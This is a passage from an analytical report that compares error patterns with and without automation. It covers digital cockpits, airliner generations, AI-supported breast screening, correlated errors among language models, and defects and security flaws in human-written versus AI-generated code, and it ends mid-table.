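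Pilots of digital cockpits were better qualified and more experienced than pilots of conventional ones, yet they had more fatal accidents per hour. The NTSB also described a new kind of failure. In 2007 one blocked air tube caused a pilot in New Mexico to lose the airspeed, altitude and rate-of-climb readings together. The screen showed that a computer had failed but not why. In a conventional cockpit the blockage would have affected only the airspeed dial.

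### The same aircraft with and without screens

Kenny's later analysis for AOPA, *The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft*, separated the aircraft by type. It covered US accidents from 2001 to 2010 among more than 20,000 piston aircraft built from 1996 to 2010. Kenny had no flight hours for individual models, so the rates are per 1,000 aircraft-years (an aircraft-year is one aircraft in service for one year).

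| Type of aircraft | Conventional: fatal accidents | Conventional: rate | Digital: fatal accidents | Digital: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna 172 and Piper PA-28, often used for training | 31 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.6 |
| More powerful established models | 60 | 1.2 | 12 | 0.7 |
| Cirrus and Columbia, fast new designs | 6 | 1.9 | 43 | 1.8 |
| All | 97 | 1.1 | 59 | 1.3 |

(The analysis prints 1.0 for the first conventional rate, but its own counts give 0.9.)

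Digital aircraft had a higher fatal accident rate than conventional aircraft overall, but a lower one within every type. This is because Cirrus and Columbia aircraft made up 51% of the digital fleet's time in service and 4% of the conventional fleet's. These fast aircraft had high fatal accident rates with either cockpit, largely because their pilots stalled them almost five times as often as pilots of comparable models. Kenny criticized the safety board for not accounting for this change in the fleet.

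If the digital aircraft of each type had crashed at the conventional rate, they would have had about 71 fatal accidents instead of 59. Without the Cirrus and Columbia aircraft, whose conventional rate is based on only six accidents, they would have had 25 instead of 16. Both differences could be due to chance. The second would also disappear if digital aircraft flew a little over a third fewer hours a year than conventional ones, and the safety board had found that they flew less. AOPA's *A brave new glass world* describes "next to no difference" between similar aircraft, which is a fair reading.

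The digital aircraft had more accidents during takeoffs, landings and abandoned landings in all three groups. The clearest case is the larger Cessnas, the 182 and 206. With digital cockpits, their fatal accident rate fell from 1.0 to 0.4, while their takeoff and landing accident rate rose from 1.5 to 2.5. This is the reverse of the exchange Wiener described, because mostly minor accidents replaced fatal ones. Kenny suggested that pilots may find the scrolling scales for speed and height harder to read than a needle on a dial, or may look at the screens when they should be looking outside. The reduction in fatal accidents is based on only four crashes, so it is less certain than the rise in minor ones.

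### Four generations of airliner

Airlines provide far more data. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides Western-built jets into four generations, each with more automation than the last.

| Generation | First in service | What changed | Fatal accidents per million flights, ten-year average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 (around 1981) |
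| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 (around 2008) |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers and terrain warnings | 0.14 (2025) |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls | 0.04 (2025) |

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, a computer relays the pilot's commands to the wings and tail, and can block a command that would stall or overstress the aircraft.

The rate also fell for each main type of fatal accident. Crashes into terrain by aircraft under control were 87% less common in generation 3 than in generation 2. Loss of control in flight was 91% less common in generation 4 than in generation 3, and running off the runway was 60% less common. These categories describe how an aircraft crashed, whatever error led to it, so the lower rates already include any crashes that automation caused. Strasbourg, for example, counts as a crash into terrain.

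Accidents have also become less likely to be fatal. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), 29% of all jet accidents since 1959 were fatal, but only 10% of those from 2016 to 2025 were. Better reporting of minor accidents could explain part of this change, but not the 60% fall in fatal accidents per departure between the last two decades, because fatal crashes are very hard to overlook.

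The exact rates depend on which accidents are counted. Airbus counted three fatal accidents in 2025, while the airline association IATA counted eight, according to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026). Airbus left out the Air India crash that killed 260 people in June 2025 because investigators had not yet settled on a cause. The aircraft was a generation 4 Boeing 787, and including the crash would add at most 0.01 fatal accidents per million flights to that generation's ten-year rate, assuming these aircraft made at least 100 million flights in the decade.

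### How much credit automation deserves

The generations flew in different eras, so the table cannot separate the effect of automation from that of other improvements. Airbus, which sold most of the generation 4 aircraft in service and has an interest in crediting the technology, also credits regulation, training and safety culture. Only the figures for generations 3 and 4 cover the same decade, and even these may reflect differences between airlines, since older aircraft often end up with poorer airlines.

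Comparing individual models gives a better idea of what fly-by-wire adds. The table shows each model's hull losses over its whole time in service. A hull loss is an aircraft destroyed or too badly damaged to be worth repairing.

| Aircraft | Generation | Hull losses with deaths, per million departures | All hull losses, per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 727 | 2 | 0.72 | 1.25 |
| Boeing 737-300 to -500 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
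| Boeing 737-600 to -900 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Airbus A320 family (original versions) | 4 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 3 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The A320, the model that crashed near Strasbourg, has about a tenth of the 727's fatal hull loss rate. But the 737-600 to -900, which has no comparable fly-by-wire system, has almost the same rate as the A320. Much of the gap between generations 3 and 4 therefore seems to come from older generation 3 models. Fly-by-wire may still prevent losses of control, but other improvements can evidently make an aircraft about as safe overall.

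The 737 MAX's rate in the table reflects two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. In both, false readings from one sensor triggered an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crews could not regain control. Two crashes are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that new automation can still make a safe family of aircraft more dangerous.

The case for automatic equipment is strongest for crashes into terrain. Over the past 20 years, the fatal rate for these crashes fell by 94%, while the share of flights with navigation computers and terrain warnings rose from 68% to 99%. Suppose that aircraft with this equipment have an 87% lower rate than aircraft without it, as the comparison of generations suggests. The spread of the equipment would then have cut the overall rate by:

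1 − (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.13) / (0.32 + 0.68 × 0.13) = 0.66

So the equipment could account for a fall of about two-thirds. Better versions of the equipment, training and other changes would have to explain the rest. This is a rough estimate, since the 87% probably includes other differences between the generations. It also attributes the fall mainly to warnings and maps, which help pilots see a problem, and not to the autopilots that fly the aircraft.

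### Breast screening with AI

A randomized trial avoids most of these difficulties. In Sweden's breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read each woman's X-rays. The MASAI trial, which began in 2021, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. The software determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination and helped them detect suspicious areas.

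*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The detection rates in the table come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarizes.

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
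| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The group with AI support had fewer missed cancers and no more false alarms, and radiologists did 44% less reading. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common, but not significantly so. The difference was about 11 women between groups of 53,000, and the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer such cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it did.

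Some radiologists in the trial may have followed wrong AI advice. Sánchez reports that in smaller studies, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. The Swedish results include the effects of any such errors, which were too few to cancel the gain.

With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared later. Because women were randomly assigned, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers in total, so roughly 1.2 more per 1,000 were probably still undetected in the control group when follow-up ended. If the extra cancers found with AI would eventually have made the women ill, they were found early. But if some would never have caused harm, the detections counted as successes in the trial include errors that led to unnecessary treatment.

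Some evidence supports the more favourable explanation. The 2026 position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which its expert panel took as a sign of real benefit. A stronger test would be whether the women in the AI group have fewer cancers at their next screening. None of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary treatment.

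Other software may reduce one kind of error while increasing another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography AI found 54.1% of cancers in a test on 115,973 past British examinations, against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read them. But it also gave more false alarms, 5.7% against 4.8%, or about five extra false alarms for each extra cancer found. In practice a second radiologist would catch some of the false alarms. When the researchers tried the system at 12 sites, the new images differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset the threshold at which it flagged a scan. A wrong threshold would have affected every woman screened with the system, much as a wrongly calibrated radiotherapy machine affects every patient treated with it.

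### When an exchange is only apparent

A tool that reduces harm can still seem to replace old errors with new ones, partly because computers keep better records. Suppose a hospital that works on paper makes 100 errors a month and records 40 of them. It then installs software that cuts the errors to 60 a month and records 48 of them. Recorded errors rise by 20%, although actual errors fall by 40%.

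Digital cockpits have the same advantage in record-keeping. Many store data on the engine and flight path, which Kenny expected would help investigators understand a flight's last minutes much better. A crash that investigators would once have called unexplained may now count as a programming error. But underreporting can create the opposite bias. The NTSB complained that faults in digital displays often went unreported because nobody had to report them. Counts of fatal accidents are less open to either bias, so they are the most reliable basis for comparing cockpits.

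Near misses are harder to count. A pilot who flies into cloud by mistake and uses the moving map to get out leaves no accident report. Kenny pointed out that this makes it impossible to measure what could be an important benefit.

Disasters are also easier to remember than the accidents a tool prevents. The crashes at Strasbourg and Nagoya are well-known examples of automation failures, but no crash that a terrain warning prevented is well known. Growth in traffic also makes safety gains harder to see. Airliners made about 1.8 million flights in 1965 and 35.2 million in 2025, so even if the risk per flight had fallen by 95%, there would be about as many crashes in the news each year. Collections of failures, such as the 121 spreadsheet incidents, similarly leave out both the errors that tools prevented and how much the tools were used.

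The hardest explanation to deal with is that people use a better tool to do harder work. A reader of the flight instructor's article argued that a digital cockpit "invites" pilots to attempt business trips in bad weather that they would otherwise have cancelled. Suppose a new cockpit cuts the risk of both instructional and personal flying by a quarter, but leads owners to spend 80% of their hours on personal trips instead of 20%. Based on the instructor's estimates, the fatal accident rate would rise from 0.71 to 1.09 per 100,000 hours.

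Whether to blame the cockpit for this rise depends on the decision being made. A pilot choosing between two aircraft for a particular trip should compare accidents on similar trips, where the digital cockpit seems about as safe or slightly safer. A regulator who wants to know whether more people will die also has to count deaths on the extra trips, and weigh them against the value of the travel. Kenny had no data on how often digital aircraft flew in cloud or at night, but wrote that more such flying would mean "increased utility at an equivalent level of safety".

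## What the older tools predict for AI assistance

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT can do part of the work of most of the tools described so far. It can correct spelling, write spreadsheet formulas, suggest diagnoses, and carry out multi-step tasks. The record of the older tools should therefore give some idea of what errors to expect. The table lists five predictions based on that record, each with a result that would count against it. A proper test of any of them would compare people who use AI with people who do the same work without it.

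| Prediction | Older tools behind it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer malformed outputs, more well-formed wrong ones | Spell-checkers, electronic prescribing | Errors that look correct become no more common |
| The same error recurs across many users of one model | Excel's gene names, miscalibrated radiotherapy machines | Users of one model err no more alike than people working separately |
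| Confident detail goes beyond the evidence | Engineering software | Exact figures and citations are wrong no more often than in human work |
| Users are wrong about what the system has seen or done | Autopilots, satellite navigation | Users can accurately describe what the system received and did |
| People do worse than they would alone when the AI is wrong | Cockpit and diagnostic aids | People catch as many problems with wrong advice as with none |

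Some results already bear on these predictions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) gave 15 language models a set of Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities such as how many piano tuners work in a city. Almost all the answers were well formed, and software could read a number from at least 98.5% of each model's answers, but only 12% to 34% of the answers were within a factor of about three of the truth. These were hard questions for fairly small models, and the figures don't show how people would have done.

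*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,042 legal questions. The best model got 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions right, but no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for the correctness of its written answers. Models whose answers kept most closely to the question tended to be less correct (a correlation of −0.46). About half of the legal rules the models cited were right, and the rest were the wrong rule or did not exist. Like a beam's sag printed to six digits, an article number can be precise and still wrong. The instructions required a legal source for each answer and the models had no internet access, so a model with a search tool might invent fewer rules.

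The same test also showed, by accident, what can happen when a system lacks a document that a question assumes it has. Some questions referred to a government resolution that the researchers had not given the models. On one of these questions, none of the 15 models chose the right option, and on another only one did. The multiple-choice format pushed the models to pick an option anyway, so a user who thought the file had uploaded would have seen an ordinary answer. The Royal Majesty's officers were in a similar position after their receiver lost its satellite signal.

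The trial of physicians who saw flawed ChatGPT suggestions had no group without AI, so it can't show whether they did worse than they would have unaided. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 8,356 scenarios in which AI agents, which act with some independence, cause trouble in particular jobs. About 31% involved wrong actions by the agent, and 21% involved workers losing their skills or their ability to oversee it. Workers found a sample of the scenarios plausible. This is weak evidence, because the prompt already mentioned over-reliance and a plausible scenario may still be rare.

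### Where AI differs from the older tools

A spreadsheet gives the same result every time, but a language model may answer the same question differently on each run. This variation tends to reduce repeated errors, because varying errors can average out and a user who asks twice may notice that the answers disagree. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions at least 30 times and split the error into a consistent part and a varying part, much like the systematic and random errors in radiotherapy. The varying part made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

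On short tasks, a model's answers may vary too little for averaging to help. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment, the error shared by all of a model's answers to a question accounted for about 91% of the variance. Averaging 30 answers typically cut the error by only 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the answers had been independent and unbiased on each question. The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may partly explain why their results differ from Hägele and colleagues'.

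Language models also have no stated range of valid use. The handbook for Sleipner A's designers gave a limit for skewed elements, though the limit was too generous. A language model will accept almost any question, and it may fail at a task people find easy after succeeding at one they find hard. This makes users more likely to misjudge its knowledge or abilities. For example, one of the Colombian questions depended on a 2024 court ruling that was too recent to be in the models' training data, and only one of the 15 got it right.

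Fluent writing tends to make errors harder to catch. A spell-checker that replaces "frantic" with "fanatic" leaves a sentence that makes no sense. A language model chooses words that fit the context, so its wrong statements usually read as well as its right ones.

The ability to check work tends to have the opposite effect. A language model could have flagged the detour to TEEPE that the flight computer accepted. It can also review a draft by a person or another model, though this helps only if the reviewing model does not make the same error.

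Finally, each new AI model makes a different mix of errors. An update can remove an error for every user at once, but it can also introduce new ones, and it makes users' knowledge of the old model's weak spots less reliable. Staff at the Australian children's hospital used one prescribing system for four years and still made errors that it helped to cause. People who use AI may have to learn a new system's weaknesses several times over four years.

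### How many independent opinions?

Excel's corrupted gene names were a common-cause error, and a widely used AI model could produce others. Sharing a model does not by itself increase the average number of errors, but it can make them occur together. Suppose that 100 hospitals use AI that is wrong on 1% of questions. If the errors are independent, about one hospital is wrong on any given question, and a doctor there who phones a colleague elsewhere will probably hear the right answer. If all the hospitals get the same answers, they are all wrong on the same 1% of questions, and the colleague will repeat the error. Once somebody discovers a shared error, though, the developer may be able to correct it for everyone.

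The value of extra opinions depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Suppose that each of n reviewers has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If m reviewers worked independently, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

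m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 100 reviewers and ρ = 0.5, this is 100/50.5, or about two. However many reviewers join, the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Number of reviewers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

### Different models, same wrong answers

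Consulting models from several companies may not provide independent opinions, because the models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On one, covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the other, covering 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, against 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

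Random picking is a weak baseline, because a good multiple-choice question includes a tempting wrong option that would attract people too. In the Colombian test, models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and Manrique and colleagues trace many of these errors to one attractive wrong option. The 87% figure may also be inflated if it counts questions that only one model missed. A majority vote of all 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

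Other researchers have measured the correlation directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) used questions from a forecasting website. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) covers trading signals. The effective number for Spiro's models comes from applying the formula to the reported correlation.

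| Study | Judgements | Correlation between errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small models, each with 2 sets of instructions | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
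| Spiro | 3 older models | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Unanimously Bullish* | 3 models | 0.96 | 1.0 |

Agreement among such models is weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

People also make correlated errors, because some questions are hard for everyone. Kohli estimated that ten people answering the same kinds of question counted as four to six independent judges. This comparison favours people somewhat, since the "right" answer was the majority view of the same group. Faulty answer keys could also explain the models' shared errors, and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes wrong labels that carry over from one test to another. But when Fortuna and Bertalanič removed the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers, the models' average shared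 error changed by only about 5%.

The formula can also understate the danger, because it uses only the correlation between pairs. Three models could each be wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, and all be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on mathematics problems. All of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, about twice the 2.3% that the pairwise correlations predicted. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, but even the low end of the confidence interval, 3.0%, is above the prediction.

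These studies show that models share errors, but they don't show that the people who use them do. Spiro tested whether forecasters had moved towards the models' answers on 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and found no clear sign of it after allowing for their movement towards the eventual outcome. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, and it used the first forecast after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was barely two months old. The forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them.

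### When one model checks another

Correlated errors limit how much a second model can catch. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two models both accept the same false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each model accepts a false claim. If both are 10% and the errors are independent, both models accept 1% of false claims. If the errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for related models under one method, both models accept 4.2%. Switching to an unrelated checker, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 3.3%. Keeping the related checker but halving both error rates instead lowers it to 2.0%.

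In one set of experiments, pairing models from different families made little difference. Both models in these pairs accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% or 8.4% for related pairs, depending on the method. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) also found that using a checker from another developer did not reduce the errors it shared with the original model.

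Hossain and colleagues got more independence by mixing strong and weak models. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent opinions from 1.9 to 3.8. But independent opinions are of limited use if they are often wrong, and the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

### Slips as a warning

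Small visible errors can protect readers by showing that a piece of work needs checking. Suppose that half of a firm's reports come from careful writers and half from careless ones. The careful writers make serious errors in 2% of their reports and typing errors in 10%, while the careless writers make serious errors in 20% and typing errors in 80%. A report with typing errors then has an 18% chance of containing a serious error, compared with 5% for one without them.

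If AI removes every typing error but no serious ones, every report looks clean, and each has an 11% chance of containing a serious error. Readers who still assume a clean report carries a 5% risk will trust it too much, even though the reports are no worse than before. If the AI also removed half of the serious errors, the readers' old level of trust would be about right.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people respond to errors they can see. The researchers showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. The tool failed once, three times or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it produced the right diagram.

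| What participants saw | Average bid |
|---|---|
| 1 error in 10 | $0.27 |
| 3 errors in 10 | $0.24 |
| 5 errors in 10 | $0.21 |
| Errors on easy diagrams | $0.23 |
| Errors on hard diagrams | $0.25 |

More errors led to lower bids. The researchers had also expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more, because such errors are surprising, but the estimated difference was only about one cent (less than the rounded averages suggest) and could easily be due to chance. In a questionnaire, errors on easy tasks did lower people's expectations of AI more, and in earlier work such errors made a system seem less accurate.

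Participants also responded weakly to the number of errors. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid up to 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a drop of 20 cents. Actual bids fell by 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, though, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the AI.

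The experiment supports the idea that visible errors reduce reliance on a tool, so removing them would increase reliance. It does not show whether reliance would become excessive, because participants learned about every failure. At work, people learn only about the errors that someone detects. If most of a tool's errors look correct, its users will see few of its failures and may trust it almost as much as a tool that rarely fails.

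### Will better models shrink every kind of error?

Thorne and Collins, who compiled the 121 spreadsheet failures, predict that AI may reduce slips such as mistyped syntax and simple transcription errors but create systematic errors. They write that if an AI-generated formula is wrong, it may be wrong everywhere people reuse it. They also expect AI to provide new defences, such as tools that help users find errors in generated formulas. Their forecast draws partly on tests from 2023 to 2025, in which models handled simple spreadsheet tasks well but often failed at complex ones.

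The opposing view is that a wrong formula is an error like any other, and better models will write fewer of them. Spell-checkers and autopilots never improved nearly as fast as language models. In the Colombian test, multiple-choice accuracy ranged from 57.7% for the weakest model to 90.5% for the strongest. Hägele and colleagues found that larger models had less error overall and improved fastest on the hardest questions. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that, on competition mathematics, using a better model helped more than giving the same model varied instructions.

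Shared errors may shrink more slowly than other errors as models improve, but they can still become less frequent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a theoretical paper on markets for expert services, assumes that progress removes individual errors faster than shared ones. If a model's error rate falls from 10% to 2% while the shared part rises from 40% to 80% of errors, shared errors still fall from 4% of answers to 1.6%.

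Hossain and colleagues' measurements make it possible to check whether this happened between weaker and stronger models. The last two columns of the table are estimates, calculated by putting the average error rates and correlations from those measurements into Gorbett and colleagues' formula.

| Task and models | Error rate | Correlation | Two models both wrong | Share of one model's errors that a second model also makes |
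|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better answer: small models | 34% | 0.20 | 16% | 47% |
| Choosing the better answer: leading models | 8% | 0.56 | 5% | 60% |
| Comparing answers for safety: small models | 35% | 0.29 | 19% | 54% |
| Comparing answers for safety: leading models | 29% | 0.60 | 21% | 72% |

When choosing the better answer, the leading models made far fewer errors of both kinds. Shared errors fell by more than two-thirds, even though a second model would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. On safety, the leading models were only slightly more accurate, and their errors were more correlated, which cancelled the gain. Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with the official answer, since safety is partly a matter of judgement. Still, the results suggest that better models reduce common-cause errors only where their accuracy improves enough to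 outweigh the increase in correlation.

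## Errors found in AI-assisted software, legal and medical work

Researchers can compare human and AI errors more closely in software than in law or medicine, because programmers keep a dated record of every change to their code and scanning programs can search that code for faults. Court records are less complete, because judges usually describe an error only after somebody has noticed it. The models range from an April 2023 version of ChatGPT to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, so any test of the five predictions has to keep track of which model made which errors.

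### The same functions, written by people and by models

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, took 507,044 Python and Java functions (short blocks of code that each do one job) that people had published on GitHub, a code-sharing website. They compared these with versions that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo, April 2023), DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote from the original programmers' short descriptions of what each function did.

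*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, September 2026) extended the comparison to 280,518 functions in C, a language often used for operating systems and devices. For C, it used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B instead of ChatGPT. In both studies, automatic scanners searched the text of each function for patterns that often cause problems, without running the code.

| Share of functions | People | OpenAI model | DeepSeek | Qwen |
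|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: missing or invalid code | 1.3% | 0.9% | 7.3% | 2.5% |
| Python: at least one defect | 55.5% | 38.7% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| Python: at least one security flaw | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java: missing or invalid code | 0.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% | 1.7% |
| Java: at least one defect | 34.3% | 35.3% | 69.9% | 27.2% |
| Java: at least one security flaw | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
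| C: missing or invalid code | 4.1% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 16.1% |
| C: at least one defect | 45.9% | 42.4% | 49.3% | 46.0% |
| C: at least one security flaw | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The first prediction was that AI would produce fewer malformed outputs, but in eight of the nine comparisons the models produced more missing or invalid code than people did. The comparison is partly unfair, because the human functions were finished, published work, while the models had one attempt and could not run their code. Most of DeepSeek's failures in Python were empty answers. Malformed code also does little harm, because it usually won't run.

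The defects differed more in kind than in number. People's Java functions tended to be too complicated, with many nested conditions that later programmers would struggle to follow. The models' functions were short and repetitive, and often accepted an input that they never used. In Python, the scanners found about 27,000 unused inputs in people's functions, 33,000 in ChatGPT's, 112,000 in DeepSeek's and 213,000 in Qwen's. An unused input can be harmless, but it can also mean that the function has a serious error. For example, a function meant to convert a price into euros at the exchange rate for a given date might accept the date but always apply today's rate. It would then return a plausible price that is wrong for every other date.

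### Fewer lines, different security flaws

Security flaws followed a similar pattern. The most common flaw in people's Python code was failing to check for unusual conditions, which appeared 13,157 times, compared with 1,539 in ChatGPT's code and 528 in DeepSeek's. But ChatGPT's code had 13,419 possible command injections, compared with 2,243 in people's code. This flaw occurs when a program passes a user's text straight to the operating system, so someone who types a command in place of a file name can make the computer run it.

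The models' functions were also only about half as long as people's. Python functions averaged 12.8 lines when people wrote them and 6.8 when ChatGPT did. ChatGPT's Python code had 56% more security flaws in total (40,035 against 25,678) and nearly three times as many per line. The count per function is the fairer measure if both versions do the same job. But Improta and colleagues think the models' code was short partly because it left out error handling and unusual cases. If so, the count per function makes the models look better than they are, and a scanner that looks for bad patterns will often fail to detect missing code. Spreadsheet inspectors also have trouble spotting omissions.

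C was the exception, with the scanners rating 13,565 flaws in people's code as serious, compared with 5,941 for gpt-oss, 6,580 for Qwen and 11,491 for DeepSeek. Many of the human flaws were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. Code from all three models had fewer of these but more race conditions, which cause trouble only when two operations happen in a particular order. Improta and colleagues describe this as a redistribution of risk.

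Even the reduction in serious flaws may come mostly from the models writing less code. Based on average code lengths, gpt-oss's code had about 20% fewer serious flaws per line than people's, Qwen's had about as many, and DeepSeek's had three times as many. Qwen's count is also too low because 16% of its C functions were missing or invalid, so the scanner could not find flaws in them.

### What a newer model still got wrong

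The models in these comparisons were well behind the best available by the time the second study appeared. To test a newer model, Improta and colleagues collected 27,346 tasks on which at least two of the older models had made the same type of error. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a sample of 600, with one attempt at each and no instructions about quality.

| Share of 200 tasks per language | Any defect: people | Any defect: Claude | Any security flaw: people | Any security flaw: Claude | Serious security flaw: people | Serious security flaw: Claude |
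|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 62.0% | 63.0% | 15.5% | 28.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Java | 57.5% | 64.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| C | 72.0% | 68.5% | 40.0% | 46.5% | 15.0% | 14.0% |

Claude's code had 933 defects in total, compared with 947 in code written by people. The types of defect were also similar. Claude's functions were nearly as long as people's in Python and Java, and Claude largely avoided the short, repetitive code that older models wrote.

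The difference in security was harder to remove. Claude's code had at least one flaw on 181 of the 600 tasks, compared with 136 for people. Most of the gap was in Python, where Claude had serious flaws on 15 tasks and people on 3. Command injections were again more common in the AI code, with 26 in Python compared with 8 in the code people wrote. The gap on everyday tasks may be smaller, because the researchers chose tasks that earlier models, rather than people, had found difficult.

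This test is also relevant to the prediction that users of one model will repeat the same errors. On 63% of the tasks, Claude made at least one error of the type for which the task was selected, although Claude was not used to select the tasks. Models from different companies therefore seem to share weaknesses in programming, much as they share wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. But anyone would probably make a particular error on some tasks. For example, a function that runs a command is likely to trigger a warning about command injection, whoever writes it.

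### What a scanner cannot see

These studies provide little evidence about whether the code did what it was supposed to do. If a function should add 5% tax but adds 15%, the scanners will find nothing wrong, because multiplying by 1.15 is valid code. Cotroneo and colleagues acknowledge that scanning misses behaviour that appears only when the code runs, and errors that depend on the surrounding program. Scanners are therefore least able to test the prediction that AI produces more well-formed errors.

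Scanners also raise false alarms. Almost half of the 429,247 defects reported in human-written Python code came from a single rule against using parts of a program that its author had marked as internal. Experienced programmers often break this rule on purpose. Without these cases, the human total falls to about 227,000, much closer to ChatGPT's 185,110. People triggered the rule about 28 times as often as ChatGPT did, so its false alarms skew the comparison.

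### A vendor's count of shallow and deep errors

The figures closest to Wiener's claim come from Apiiro, which sells software for finding security risks in code. Apiiro's *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025) covers several thousand developers at very large companies who used various AI coding assistants.

| Type of error | Reported change with AI |
|---|---|
| Simple syntax errors | −76% |
| Logic bugs | More than −60% |
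| Flaws in the design of the system | +153% |
| Privilege-escalation paths (ways for users to gain powers they should not have) | +322% |

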